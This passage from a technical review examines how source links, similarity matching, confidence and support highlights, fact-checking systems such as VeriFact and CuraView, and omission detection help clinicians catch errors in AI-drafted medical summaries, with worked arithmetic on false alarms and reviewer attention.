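Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman (2026), in *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface*, describe the matching process in enough detail to show where it can go wrong. Their system summarises long patient histories and combines both ways of linking. While writing, it keeps a record of the note behind each summary sentence. A later step then searches that note for the best matching sentence:

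1. The software converts the note to plain text and splits it at line breaks, bullet points, wide gaps and dashes followed by a space. A standard language tool then divides the pieces into sentences. The software does not correct spelling or expand abbreviations.
2. A language model called all-mpnet-base-v2 turns every sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sentences with similar meanings should receive similar lists.
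3. The software calculates the cosine similarity between the summary sentence and each sentence in the note.
4. It selects the sentence with the highest score, and only that one.
5. If the score is at least 0.70, it classes the summary sentence as "verified". Below that, the class is "unverified", but the sentence stays clickable.
6. When the clinician clicks on the summary sentence, the note opens beside it, scrolls to the selected sentence and highlights it.

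Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists of numbers, a and b, point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results. Dividing by the product of their lengths makes the score depend only on direction. A score of 1 means the two lists point in exactly the same direction.

The developers reviewed matches internally and chose 0.70 to separate clinically meaningful matches from loose ones. They describe this as calibration informed by clinicians rather than formal statistical validation. They do not report how often a "verified" sentence was wrong.

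The design also shows only one source sentence per statement, even when a summary sentence draws on several sentences in the note. This keeps the screen simple, and participants found a single location intuitive. But a summary sentence can contain two facts, and the highlighted source may cover only one.

### Why a wrong dose can count as verified

Text similarity can miss a wrong dose, as Fault A shows. The draft lists "metoprolol 50 mg once daily", but the chart lists "metoprolol 25 mg once daily". We can illustrate the problem roughly by using simple word counts instead of embeddings. Each phrase has five words and they share four, so the cosine similarity is 4 ÷ (√5 × √5) = 0.80, and the wrong dose passes the threshold of 0.70.

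A statement that drops a negation scores even higher. "No evidence of pneumonia" and "evidence of pneumonia" share three words, so their similarity score is 3 ÷ (√4 × √3) = 0.87, although they have opposite meanings.

The result is worse for the complete medication line. The draft puts both drugs in one sentence: "Medication: metoprolol 50 mg once daily, furosemide 40 mg once daily." If the chart lists each drug on its own line, the same word count gives 0.76 for the metoprolol line and 0.87 for the furosemide line. The system would pick the furosemide line, where the dose is correct, and class the whole sentence as verified. The doctor would click, see a matching dose and might never check the metoprolol.

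Real embeddings do not count words, so the actual scores could be higher or lower. But topic strongly influences these scores, and two sentences about the same drug are close in topic. In an example from Small and colleagues, a note about pneumonia scores as more similar to one about influenza than to one about a knee replacement. Parambath and colleagues report no test with altered doses or dropped negations, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of these errors would pass.

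In the study of hospital summaries at NYU Langone, residents changed 31.5% of the AI text, but the embedding of the whole text moved by only 2.4%, a cosine similarity of about 0.976. This shows that a lot of editing can leave similarity almost unchanged. Some of the edits were probably cosmetic, and the researchers compared whole documents with a different embedding model, so the figure does not carry over to single sentences.

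Similarity scores can also be too low when the source does support the statement. "Kidney function worsened" is a fair summary of "creatinine rose from 1.1 to 2.3", but the two share no words, and a general embedding model may score them below the threshold. Similarity is a reasonable way to find the passage that a clinician should read. To check whether the passage supports the statement, the software has to compare the claims themselves and flag those that disagree.

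It is unclear how much the "verified" label influenced participants. They praised the absence of permanent citation markers and confidence indicators, so the label was probably not prominent. A product that displayed it as a green tick would present a high similarity score as assurance that the dose is correct.

### What studies show about error detection

The most direct evidence that links expose errors comes mainly from patients. Kambhamettu and colleagues recruited 21 people, 16 of them from a patient and family advisory council, and analysed results from the 20 who finished. Participants answered questions about short medical notes with GPT-4 summaries beside them. In one part of the study, each summary contained a real hallucination that either contradicted the note or went beyond it. Each participant answered four questions in this part, two with links and two without.

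With links, participants answered 28 of 40 questions correctly (70%), compared with 5 of 40 (12.5%) without links. They also answered faster, taking 1.8 minutes on average instead of 2.9. Guessing would rarely have helped, since each question had five options and an answer counted as correct only if the participant got every option right. When the summaries contained no errors, the difference in accuracy was smaller (90% with links and 75% without) and could have been due to chance.

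The effect is large, but the task gave participants a good deal of help. To answer each question, they had to notice a disagreement between the summary and the note, so the question itself steered them towards the error. A doctor signing a draft gets no such question. The notes were also short, typically about 300 words, whereas a hospital chart can run to hundreds of pages. None of the errors was an omission. The study shows that links help lay readers resolve a discrepancy once something has drawn them to the right place, but it doesn't show how often clinicians would find that place unprompted.

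Most studies with clinicians have not measured whether links help them detect unsupported statements. Parambath and colleagues ran half-hour video sessions with 46 medical students, residents and senior doctors between November 2023 and January 2024. Participants thought aloud while reviewing summaries of two invented charts. They rated the interface 86.25 out of 100 on the System Usability Scale, a standard ten-question survey. The researchers had refined the summaries using clinicians' feedback and did not plant errors. They state that they did not measure whether participants detected unsupported statements and cannot tell whether the links improve detection. All three researchers hold shares in Abstractive Health, the company that developed the interface.

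Verma and colleagues measured accuracy by having eight physicians each answer 19 questions about the heart failure history of the same eight patients. For half the patients they had only the chart, and for the others they also had an AI summary with references. They answered 86.7% of the questions correctly with access to a summary and 88.1% without, a difference that chance could easily explain. Access to the summaries did not save a significant amount of time either.

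The abstract gives more favourable figures, 88.0% with summaries and 86.4% without, but these compare answers where physicians chose to use the summary with answers based on the chart alone. Physicians may have used the summary for easier questions, so it is fairer to compare answers by whether physicians had access to it. No group received summaries without references, so the study cannot separate the effect of the links from that of the summaries.

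The Scout trial has the same gap. Twenty clinicians and other staff in seven specialties each completed ten cases, five with Scout and five with the ordinary record. When they used Scout, they had instructions to verify their work in the tool or in the record. They finished 37.6% faster with Scout, and their accuracy was not inferior, based on a limit of half a point on a scale from 0 to 10. Senior physicians scored the work without knowing which tool the participants had used. But Gao and colleagues did not include error detection among the trial's endpoints, and measuring what the citations contributed would require a comparison with a version of Scout that lacks them.

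The Stanford workflow was also piloted for ten weeks on a hospital ward, where 11 physicians received a new draft by email every night. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), each statement had a link to its source note. The physicians used AI text in 57% of 384 discharge summaries. In detailed feedback on 100 drafts, they reported factual mistakes in 20 and invented content in two, while omissions were more common. They rated one draft as likely to cause moderate harm. According to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*, two independent investigators immediately reviewed that draft and concluded that the instruction in question posed no risk.

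The physicians never reported a citation error. The links may have been excellent, or the physicians may not have opened the wrong ones. The fellows who checked every link for Kambhamettu and colleagues found that 12 of 159 were wrong. Both results may be accurate, because the Stanford model was newer and its links led only to whole notes, which are easier to get right than links to phrases. Counts of opened citations would help explain the difference.

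NYU Langone missed a chance to test links directly. After the study in which edited AI drafts retained more confabulations than edited physician accounts, Small and colleagues worked with Epic to add citations to the drafts. Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, call citations a key feature for busy clinicians but warn that human vigilance is limited. Repeating the experiment with citations hidden in half of the new drafts would show whether residents leave fewer errors when they can see the citations.

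### Links to a recording

The source for a visit note is a conversation. Commercial software such as Abridge's Linked Evidence and Microsoft's Dragon Copilot links note text to the transcript or audio. In a typical design, speech recognition stores the time of each word. The software matches a statement to a passage in the transcript and uses the stored times to start playback there.

A link has to lead to the audio to expose a transcription error, such as the misheard facemask instruction. Even the audio may not show what was said. In the chest pain consultation from the scribe census, a clinician who played the clip would find only that the patient's answer about allergies is inaudible. She would then have to rely on her memory or ask the patient again, which is still much better than signing an unsupported aspirin allergy into the record.

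Plans that the speaker later retracts are harder to catch. Suppose a doctor says, "I'd like to raise the metoprolol to 50." Five minutes later the patient mentions feeling dizzy, and the doctor decides to leave the dose at 25. If the draft contains the higher dose, a link to the first remark supports it word for word, and a ten-second clip leaves out the later decision. The software could list every mention of the drug in the conversation, so that the clinician sees the last one too.

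Other information is never spoken. A patient may point to her left knee and say that it hurts "here", or a doctor may listen to the lungs and say nothing because they sound normal. If the draft then describes clear lungs, the statement has no basis in the recording, but it may be true. The clinician who did the examination can tell whether it is, but if she often sees true findings without links, she may stop treating a missing link as a warning. Doctors can avoid this by stating their findings aloud during the examination.

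Fox and colleagues list the origin of examination findings among the areas where scribe failures concentrate and the signing clinician is the only remaining check. Their census included telephone consultations, whose recordings could not have contained a physical examination. An examination finding with no link to the recording would have been a useful signal in those cases, provided the software did not link it to a loosely related remark instead.

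Audio links also last only as long as the recording. If a product deletes the recording once the clinician signs the note, links that worked on the evening of the visit may no longer work a year later, when a patient complains that she never reported an allergy or never agreed to a treatment. The transcript alone can't resolve a dispute about a misheard word. If the transcript is deleted too, the signed note, with any errors the clinician missed, is the main evidence of what the patient said.

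If a hospital keeps every recording, a data breach would expose private remarks from consultations, sometimes about relatives who never agreed to a recording. The hospital could keep only the clips behind important statements, such as doses and allergies. That would reduce the amount of private material, but in the metoprolol example it would keep the doctor's first plan and delete the moment when she changed her mind.

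### Choosing which links to open

A link can expose an error only if the reader opens it and notices the discrepancy. Suppose a draft has 20 statements, each with a link, and one statement is false. A reader who opens five links at random has a 25% chance of opening the false statement's link. If she notices 90% of discrepancies when she opens the link, her chance of catching the error is 22.5%.

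Opening every link would raise it to 90%, but few clinicians have the time. The experts who checked summaries and links for Kambhamettu and colleagues needed 10 to 25 minutes per note, though each summary was only about 150 words. They were also proposing corrections in a Word document, which is slower than clicking through a finished interface. Even if clinicians needed only a quarter of that time, checking a day's drafts in full would use up much of the time the AI saved.

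Defenders of links reply that clinicians don't choose which statements to check at random. Participants in Parambath's sessions wanted to check statements that were important, surprising or likely to affect a decision, and were content to leave the rest. In the example, if a reader still makes only five clicks but they include the false statement 80% of the time, her chance of catching it rises to 72%.

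Verma and colleagues offer some evidence that physicians are selective about when they check the chart. They relied on the summary alone for 69.5% of the questions overall, including 82.7% of those about past heart procedures, but only 51.7% of those about doses of diuretics (drugs that remove excess fluid) and 27.6% of those about reasons to avoid ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drugs. Physicians may have taken more care where a mistake would be dangerous, or they may have gone to the chart because the summary did not contain the answer.

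The disagreement is about whether readers doubt the statements that are wrong. In the study by Kambhamettu and colleagues, lay participants without links gave wrong answers to seven out of eight questions about hallucinations, but they were about as confident as when they had links. People who felt that sure of a wrong answer would have had little reason to check it. Clinicians know more medicine and should notice implausible statements more often, but even an expert has little reason to doubt a plausible error, such as a common dose of a common drug.

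Links may also reassure readers who do not use them. One of Parambath's participants said that clicking through to the exact line "makes it much easier to trust the summary". That trust is justified for the lines the clinician has opened, but it may extend to lines they have not opened, because a draft full of links looks already checked. Kambhamettu and colleagues also raise the concern that a wrong link could lead readers to overestimate how accurate a claim is.

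Researchers could answer part of the question with click logs, since software can easily record which links a reader opens. Neither Parambath and colleagues nor Verma and colleagues report such counts. A planted-error study could log clicks and compare two versions of the same draft, one with links and one without. Designers would need to make a link more noticeable if reviewers missed an error because they never opened it, or make the source easier to compare with the draft if reviewers opened the link and still missed the error. Fox and colleagues propose measuring which of their verified scribe errors clinicians catch at a realistic review speed, and their published findings would supply the material for such a study.

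### The four faults with links

In the discharge summary, links help most with the wrong dose and least with the missing blood thinner.

| Fault | Where a link could lead | Effect on the doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| A: metoprolol 50 mg | Medication chart with 25 mg | Exposes the error if she opens the link and compares the numbers |
| B: lungs clear | Nowhere, or to a loosely related passage | A missing link is a warning; a poor match may reassure her |
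| C: apixaban left out | Nowhere, because the draft has no statement to link | No direct help |
| D: penicillin allergy | Allergy list with the same mistake | Confirms the error |

For fault A, each drug needs its own link. For fault B, the software must be able to leave a statement unlinked. If the chart contains a chest X-ray report with the words "lungs clear", a matching step may well select it because the wording is almost identical. A hurried doctor could easily overlook that the report describes an X-ray, not an examination with a stethoscope.

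Kahl and colleagues note that missing information is harder to detect than hallucinations, and links do little to change that. If the doctor clicks on "known atrial fibrillation" and the link opens a full progress note, she might come across the bleed by accident, because the decision to stop apixaban may be a few lines further down. If the link shows only a single sentence, she loses that chance.

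To catch fault D, the doctor needs a second source that contradicts the first. One participant in the study by Kambhamettu and colleagues found an error in a source note after reading it with the links, so closer reading can expose mistakes in the chart itself. But a system that shows only the best match will open the allergy list, not the clinic letter with the test result. A link that listed every mention of penicillin in the chart would also show the doctor the letter.

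## Highlighting doubtful or unsupported passages

A flag is a visible mark, such as a yellow background, on a passage that the software has classed as doubtful or unsupported. Flags show the doctor which statements may need checking, whereas source links alone leave the doctor to choose. If only "metoprolol 50 mg" were highlighted in a summary, the doctor would probably check that dose first, and a link beside it could open the medication chart.

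A clinician reviewing a draft has to know what a yellow highlight means. Interfaces often use one colour to mark both the model's uncertainty about what it wrote and a lack of support in the source record, but a passage can have either problem without the other.

### Uncertainty and lack of support

A language model writes one token at a time and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software can record these probabilities and mark the words where the choice was close. Suppose that after "metoprolol" the model gave "50" a probability of 0.55 and "25" a probability of 0.40. These probabilities are close, so the software could colour the dose.

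The software can also have the model write the summary several times and compare the results. If six of ten versions contain 50 mg and four contain 25 mg, the dose is doubtful. Repeated sampling takes more computing time than using token probabilities, but the comparison can ignore differences in wording. A token's probability may be low merely because a synonym would fit equally well. Flagging "breathlessness" because the model could have written "dyspnoea" or "shortness of breath" would waste the doctor's time.

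RadFlag uses repeated samples to check AI-written radiology reports. *CuraView* (Ye, He et al., 2026) cites an evaluation in which the reports that RadFlag marked as high-risk contained 4.2 hallucinations on average, while those it accepted still contained 1.9.

Both methods measure how likely the model was to write something else, and neither checks the draft against the chart. A support check compares the finished statement with the source record, regardless of the model's confidence.

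In Fault B, the model may be confident in an unsupported statement. "Lungs clear on auscultation" is a stock phrase in discharge summaries, so a model may give it a high probability and write it in all ten versions, although nobody recorded a lung examination. Ye and colleagues mention a similar pattern in Med-HALT, a test of medical question answering, where hallucinations often came with high confidence scores.

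Fault D is a false statement that passes both checks. The allergy list contains penicillin, so the model is likely to write it with high probability, and a support check will find the entry.

| Fault | Uncertainty check | Support check |
|---|---|---|
| A: metoprolol 50 mg | Marks the dose if 25 and 50 had similar probabilities | Marks the dose if the search finds the medication chart |
| B: lungs clear | Probably leaves it unmarked | Marks it, unless an X-ray report passes for an examination |
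| C: apixaban left out | Has no text to mark | Has no text to mark |
| D: penicillin allergy | Probably leaves it unmarked | Leaves it unmarked, unless the search also finds the clinic letter |

Uncertain passages and unsupported passages call for different responses. If the model was uncertain about a dose, the doctor can look it up. If a statement about a lung exam has no source, looking it up won't help, and she has to ask whether a colleague examined the lungs, examine them herself or delete the statement. If both kinds of passage had the same yellow mark, she would have to work out which response she needs.

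### How VeriFact checks a draft

VeriFact is a research system from Stanford University that checks support. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a process that resembles a clinician's chart review:

1. A language model rewrites the draft as propositions, short sentences that each make one claim. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *FactEHR*, call this "fact decomposition".
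2. The software splits every note in the patient's record in the same way. It stores the resulting facts with the date, the type of note and the type of author.
3. For each proposition, the software searches the stored facts for similar meaning and for shared words. A second model then reads each candidate fact together with the proposition and ranks the candidates by relevance. The software keeps up to 50.
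4. A language model acting as judge receives the proposition and the selected facts. It assigns one of three labels and writes a reason.
5. The software adds up the labels and produces a score sheet for the whole text.

"Supported" means that the record fully supports the proposition. "Not supported" means that the record contradicts the proposition or only partly supports it. "Not addressed" means that the record does not mention the matter, so the proposition may be a fabrication or new information from the clinician.

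The first step separates the metoprolol claim from the furosemide claim, so the correct furosemide dose can't mask the wrong metoprolol dose. In the fourth step, the judge compares the claim with the facts instead of scoring their similarity.

Chung and colleagues show VeriFact's output for an AI-written account of a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection. VeriFact classed 27 of the account's 30 propositions as supported. One of the other three stated that doctors had intubated the patient because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, they had intubated him for a procedure and removed the tube shortly afterwards. VeriFact also found no mention in his record of the vomiting that the account listed among his first symptoms.

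Splitting a text into claims can introduce errors. One AI-written summary listed several tests and said they showed no sign of various conditions. The model turned this into the claim that an ultrasound scan of the heart had shown no infection around the eyes. A flag on that claim would confuse a doctor who saw only the original sentence.

How the software searches the record matters even more than how it splits the text into claims. In one configuration, VeriFact's labels matched clinicians' labels for 72.1% of the claims in AI-written text when it retrieved five facts per claim, and for 89.3% when it retrieved 50. These figures treat "not supported" and "not addressed" as one label. Agreement fell to 84.1% when the software searched only the current admission.

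Fault D also needs a wide search. The letter that disproves the penicillin allergy is two years old, so only a search that goes beyond the current stay could find it. If the software searched the whole record, the judge might receive both the allergy list and the letter. But VeriFact treats everything in the record as true, and Chung and colleagues warn that old errors can remain in the chart after a newer note corrects them. The dates could settle the penicillin conflict, but they found little benefit from sorting the facts by date, which suggests to them that the judge made little use of time.

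### How well VeriFact agrees with clinicians

*MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) describes the test data for the final study, published in *NEJM AI* in December 2025. The researchers used records from 2001 to 2012 for 100 patients at a Boston hospital. Each patient had two accounts of the hospital stay, one written by a physician and the other by a language model. They split these accounts into 13,070 propositions, some whole sentences and others single claims.

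Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each proposition after searching the patient's notes. The majority label became the reference answer. If all three disagreed, two more clinicians labelled the proposition, and a third person helped settle any remaining dispute.

In the published study, VeriFact matched the reference answers in up to 93.2% of cases, while the clinicians agreed with one another in at most 88.5%, according to HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). The preprint reported 92.7% for VeriFact and concluded that the system seems to check facts better than the average clinician.

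That conclusion is too strong, because the two percentages measure different things. VeriFact's figure is its agreement with a majority vote, which removes many individual mistakes, while the clinicians' figure is the agreement between two individuals, either of whom may be mistaken. If every clinician gave the right label 94% of the time, with independent errors and only two possible labels, two clinicians would agree in 0.94² + 0.06² = 88.7% of cases. The 88.5% agreement between clinicians is therefore consistent with each being right about 94% of the time, which would be no worse than VeriFact. On single claims from AI-written text, VeriFact's figure in the preprint is only 88.8%.

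When errors are rare, overall agreement is also a poor measure of how well a program finds them. If 90% of the statements in a text are supported, a program that labels everything "supported" will agree with the clinicians 90% of the time but find no errors.

The clinicians often disagreed about the claims that matter most for flagging. For single claims in AI-written text, agreement was 34.0% where at least one clinician had chosen "not supported", and 31.1% where at least one had chosen "not addressed". Selecting claims this way explains part of the drop, because a two-to-one split counts as agreement in only one of three pairs, or 33%. But the figures would have been far higher if the clinicians had usually been unanimous about unsupported claims. A doctor may therefore see a flag as a false alarm even when most of her colleagues would agree with it.

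VeriFact also had trouble distinguishing "not supported" from "not addressed". It tended to choose the first where clinicians chose the second, and its agreement with them improved when the researchers merged the two labels. Chung and colleagues point out that a clinician would respond differently to each. Giving each label its own colour would be more helpful in principle, but some passages would be shown in the wrong colour.

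The score may also fall once a doctor starts to edit. Physicians' own accounts contained information from bedside conversations and notes missing from the dataset. VeriFact's agreement on single claims from these accounts was only 79.2%, even with the two labels merged. If the software rechecks the draft after each edit, it may flag facts the doctor added from memory. It could avoid this by labeling these additions as the doctor's and leaving them out of the check.

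Speed is the better argument for automatic checking. For the preprint's slightly larger set of 13,290 propositions, the clinicians needed 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement. At that pace, checking the 30 propositions about the man with the bile duct infection would take more than an hour. *Artificial Authority*, a review of language models as judges in healthcare, describes another system that scored the overall quality of a record summary in 22 seconds, compared with about ten minutes for a physician. Its scores agreed well with clinicians' scores, although a doctor can't tell from a score for the whole summary which sentence to distrust.

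CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare* lists other limits that the researchers acknowledge, including that they used only one dataset and one language model to write the summaries. Most importantly, the study measured whether VeriFact's labels match those of clinicians who had time to search the chart, not whether seeing the labels helps a hurried doctor correct more errors.

### CuraView and planted contradictions

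CuraView, a detector that Ye and colleagues presented in 2026, also checks discharge summaries against the patient's record. It builds a graph that links the patient's diagnoses, medicines, test results and dates. For each sentence in the summary, it retrieves the relevant part of the graph and assigns one of four grades: strong support, weak support, no support or contradiction. A wrong metoprolol dose would count as a contradiction, and the sentence about clear lungs as having no support.

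The researchers tested CuraView on 1,103 sentences from the records of 50 patients. A language model had planted errors in the text, for example by changing a dose or removing a negation. CuraView found 90.9% of the contradictions (recall), and 76.5% of the sentences it classed as contradictions were real contradictions (precision). These figures are more useful to a designer than VeriFact's overall agreement because they separate missed errors from false alarms.

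Planted errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. Changing a blood pressure from 120/80 to 180/120 creates a conflict with one entry in the record. A summary with the wrong reason for a medication change, like the diabetes example in the first section, can still have the correct drug, dose and date, so a detector would have to identify that the reason differs from the one in the record.

### Why most flags can be false alarms

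The precision of a flag depends on how many errors the text contains. A 60-sentence hospital summary might, for example, have three wrong sentences. That number is plausible given a study by Williams and colleagues, cited by Ye and colleagues, in which AI-written discharge narratives averaged 2.91 errors and physicians' versions averaged 1.82, though those counts included omissions.

Suppose the detector catches 80% of the wrong sentences and misfires on 10% of the correct ones. On average it produces 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 true flags and 57 × 0.1 = 5.7 false ones:

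precision = 2.4 ÷ (2.4 + 5.7) ≈ 30%

The detector leaves nine in ten correct sentences unflagged, but about seven in ten of its flags are still false alarms because correct sentences outnumber wrong ones 19 to 1.

If the drafts improve and the detector stays the same, precision falls. With one wrong sentence in 60, the same detector would produce 0.8 true flags and 5.9 false ones, a precision of 12%. The doctor would see almost as many highlights as before, but fewer would mark real errors.

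The same arithmetic applies to CuraView. If a fifth of its test sentences contained contradictions, its recall and precision imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the other sentences. In the Tortus AI study, 1.47% of sentences contained hallucinations. At that rate, CuraView would produce about 13 true flags and 69 false ones per 1,000 sentences, and its precision would drop from 76.5% to 16%. The exact figure depends on the assumed fifth, but precision will nearly always be higher on a test full of planted errors than on real drafts.

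Even 30% precision is somewhat useful. A highlighted sentence has a three in ten chance of being wrong, compared with one in 20 for the draft as a whole, and the doctor can find most of the errors by checking eight sentences instead of 60. But she may not keep checking when most highlights are false alarms. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, list alert fatigue, the habit of ignoring warnings after too many of them, among the main barriers for a widely used model that predicts sepsis.

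A vendor can raise precision by flagging only the clearest cases. If the detector in the 60-sentence example flagged only 2% of correct sentences but caught half of the errors, it would produce on average 1.5 true flags and 1.1 false ones. Precision would rise to 57%, but half of the errors would now be unmarked. The scribe census showed that a model's instructions can strongly affect how many errors it reports, so the amount of highlighting may depend on a setting that the doctor never sees.

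### When flags make reviewers miss more

A reader who sees yellow on some sentences may take the plain ones as checked. A simple model shows when this would do more harm than the flags do good:

total detection = s·f + (1 − s)·u

With flags, the share of errors corrected is sf + (1 − s)u, where s is the share of errors the software flags, f is the share of flagged errors the reader corrects, and u is the share of unflagged errors the reader corrects. In Biro's experiment, physicians without flags corrected about a third of the faulty drafts. Flags help if the total is above that third and do harm if it is below.

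Suppose the reader corrects 33.3% of errors without flags and 90% of flagged errors. If the software flags only a tenth of the errors, the flags do harm when u, the share of unflagged errors she corrects, falls below (0.333 − 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ 0.9 = 0.27, so a small lapse in her attention to the plain text is enough. If the software flags three tenths of the errors, u can fall to about 0.09 before she would be better off without flags.

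| Share of errors flagged (s) | Flags do harm if u falls below, when f = 0.9 | Flags do harm if u falls below, when f = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| 50% | Never | 0.17 |
| 80% | Never | Never |

A detector that catches one error in ten is therefore better than none only if readers check the unflagged text almost as carefully as they would without it.

False alarms may lower f, because a doctor who has dismissed 30 false flags in a week may dismiss the next true one as well. The right-hand column shows how much less careless she can then be elsewhere. False alarms may also lower u, because they take time she could spend on the unhighlighted text.

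The share s has to be measured against all errors, including omissions. If half of all errors are omissions, a detector that catches 80% of the errors in the text catches only 40% of the total. In the running example, a good support check would flag the wrong dose and the invented examination, so s is 50%.

With f at 0.9, the table shows that flags can't do harm at that level. But the formula counts all errors equally, and the missing apixaban is probably worse than the other three faults. Suppose the doctor corrects nine in ten flagged errors, but the share of unflagged errors she detects falls from a third to a tenth. Total detection rises from 33% to 50%, so a hospital that looked only at the total would count this as a success, even though her chance of noticing the missing apixaban drops by more than two thirds.

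### Experiments with readers

In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested highlights on AI-written code. Thirty programmers worked with the code under three conditions: no highlights, highlights on the tokens the model had given the lowest probability, and highlights on the tokens a programmer was most likely to edit.

With the highlights based on likely edits, the programmers worked faster and made more targeted changes, and they preferred these highlights. The highlights based on low probability were no more helpful than plain code. One likely reason is that a model often assigns low probability to harmless choices, such as the name of a variable. In a clinical draft, the same might happen with the choice between "breathlessness" and "dyspnoea".

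The result suggests that vendors could train flags on the passages that clinicians usually edit. But many edits only tidy the layout or add new facts, so a flag trained on all of them might mark untidy paragraphs and miss a well-written but unsupported statement that the patient's lungs are clear. Vendors would first have to pick out the edits that corrected errors.

In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked participants to choose between cars using an AI search tool. Participants tended to rely on the tool's answers even when these were wrong. In a second experiment, the researchers coloured parts of the answers according to the model's confidence, and participants then spotted wrong information much more often and made better decisions.

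The two results are compatible. In the car experiment, a decision could depend on one measurement, and the colour drew attention to the doubtful number. Fault A is similar if the model was uncertain between two doses. Fault B is different because the invented examination would have no warning colour if the model generated it with high confidence.

*Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, which used medical text. Participants saw real discharge instructions side by side with versions by GPT-4o, some accurate and others with wrong medical details in three places. Half of the participants saw key passages of the AI version in bold. The researchers ran the study with 338 business students and repeated it with 563 people recruited online.

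Participants trusted the accurate versions more than the altered ones, but bold text had no significant effect on trust in either group. People who said they habitually relied on AI distinguished less sharply between accurate and altered text, and bold passages did not help them either.

The study by Ahmed and colleagues is weak evidence against flags because its bold type marked key passages, whether right or wrong, rather than doubtful ones. The study also measured trust through three survey questions. A reader might find one altered dose and still give the text a middling score, so the scores don't show how many errors participants noticed.

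The participants in these experiments were programmers, car buyers and lay readers, so the results may not apply to clinicians signing drafts. Doctors know more medicine than the students did, but they have less time than most volunteers and see many more drafts.

A planted-error study with clinicians should report flagged and unflagged errors separately, because a good overall result could hide a drop in u, the share of unflagged errors that clinicians catch. Researchers would need to decide in advance which errors the software flags, and show the same errors without flags to a second group. To detect a fall in u from a third to a sixth, with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, each group would need about 105 encounters with the errors left unflagged in the first group. If each clinician met two of these errors, and the results for the two had a correlation of 0.1, each group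 would need 58 clinicians. The drafts should also contain false flags at a realistic rate, because no product that hospitals can buy flags errors perfectly.

### Repairing a sentence silently or showing it

Software that can detect an unsupported sentence could also rewrite it before the doctor sees the draft, which would then contain fewer errors and no highlighting. Chung and colleagues suggest this use for VeriFact, whose scores could determine whether an application accepts a text or rejects and revises it.

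Silent repair can reduce the number of errors. In the 60-sentence summary, the software would rewrite 2.4 wrong sentences and 5.7 correct ones. If it fixed 90% of those wrong sentences and damaged 10% of those correct ones, the summary would contain about 1.4 wrong sentences instead of three. At the same 90% repair rate, errors would increase only if the software damaged more than 38% of the correct sentences it rewrote.

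Correcting an error is a separate skill from detecting one. In *MEDEC*, Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2025) gave language models and two doctors clinical texts, about half of which contained one planted medical error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best model at deciding whether a text contained an error. It was right for 70.2% of the texts, compared with 79.6% and 71.6% for the doctors. A different model, o1-preview, wrote the corrections closest to the reference answers.

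Both models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. The task also required medical knowledge, and the models had no separate record for comparison. The study's more lasting lesson is that repairs are hard to score. On a scale based on similarity to the reference text, one doctor's corrections scored 0.45 and the other's scored 0.71. The first doctor may have been wrong more often, or may have worded correct answers differently. A vendor that reports that its software repairs most errors should therefore explain who judged the repairs.

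Silent repair can also turn a false alarm into an omission. The easiest way to repair an unsupported sentence is to delete it, which works for fault B if nobody listened to the patient's lungs. But if a colleague did listen and forgot to record it, the software removes a true finding, and the doctor sees no gap where the sentence used to be. If the software had flagged the sentence instead, the false alarm would have taken her only a moment to deal with.

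A repaired draft is also harder to check automatically. If the software revises the text until the detector finds nothing wrong, the detector has missed every error that remains. Running it again would highlight nothing, and s would be close to zero for those errors. In VeriFact's preprint, the same language model wrote the AI summaries and judged them, so it may have failed to recognize some of its own errors. The final study also tested judges from other model families. Using one of these for the last check would help, as long as it makes different mistakes.

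A draft that needed eight repairs looks as tidy as one that needed none, but a doctor might read it more carefully if she knew about the repairs. The software could show her the number of repairs and keep the original wording one click away, so she wouldn't have to see every rejected sentence.

Some corrections are safe enough to make without asking. If the draft has the wrong admission date and every entry in the chart has the same correct one, a flag would only add clutter. A discrepancy in the metoprolol dose is less clear. If the draft has 50 mg and the medication chart has 25 mg, the doctor may have decided on 50 mg that morning and not yet changed the order. The software could put 25 mg in the draft and mark the change, so that she can see both doses and confirm one.

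The penicillin allergy should stay visible even if the software finds the clinic letter. The record contains two conflicting entries. If the software silently chose the newer one, the summary would be right but the allergy list would still be wrong, and the next draft or the next doctor could copy the error. A flag that shows both entries gives the doctor a reason to correct the list.

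## Showing what the draft leaves out

Source links and highlights can only attach to text that is in the draft. The discharge summary in the running example omits apixaban, the blood thinner that the ward team stopped after a bleed (fault C), so there is nothing to link or highlight. To show the doctor this omission, the software has to start from the chart, find the decision to stop apixaban and confirm that it is missing from the draft.

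Finding omissions is harder than checking a statement in the draft, because a chart contains far more than any summary should. The notes for one hospital stay can run to several hundred sentences. The software has to decide which of them matter and whether the draft already covers them, and a mistake in either decision can hide an omitted drug such as apixaban. Designers have presented the results as a list of missing facts, as marks in the source, or as a checklist of required content.

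### A list of missing facts

Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, describe software that lists what an AI-drafted hospital summary may have left out. It learns what belongs in a summary from 5,000 past admissions for which clinicians wrote the summaries themselves:

1. A language model compares every sentence in the old notes with the clinician's summary. It records whether the summary states the content directly, reflects it indirectly or leaves it out.
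2. A smaller model learns from these labels to predict how likely a clinician would be to include a given sentence.
3. For a new patient, the software scores every sentence in the notes and keeps the top 100.
4. A language model checks those 100 against the AI draft, and the software lists the ones that the draft does not cover.

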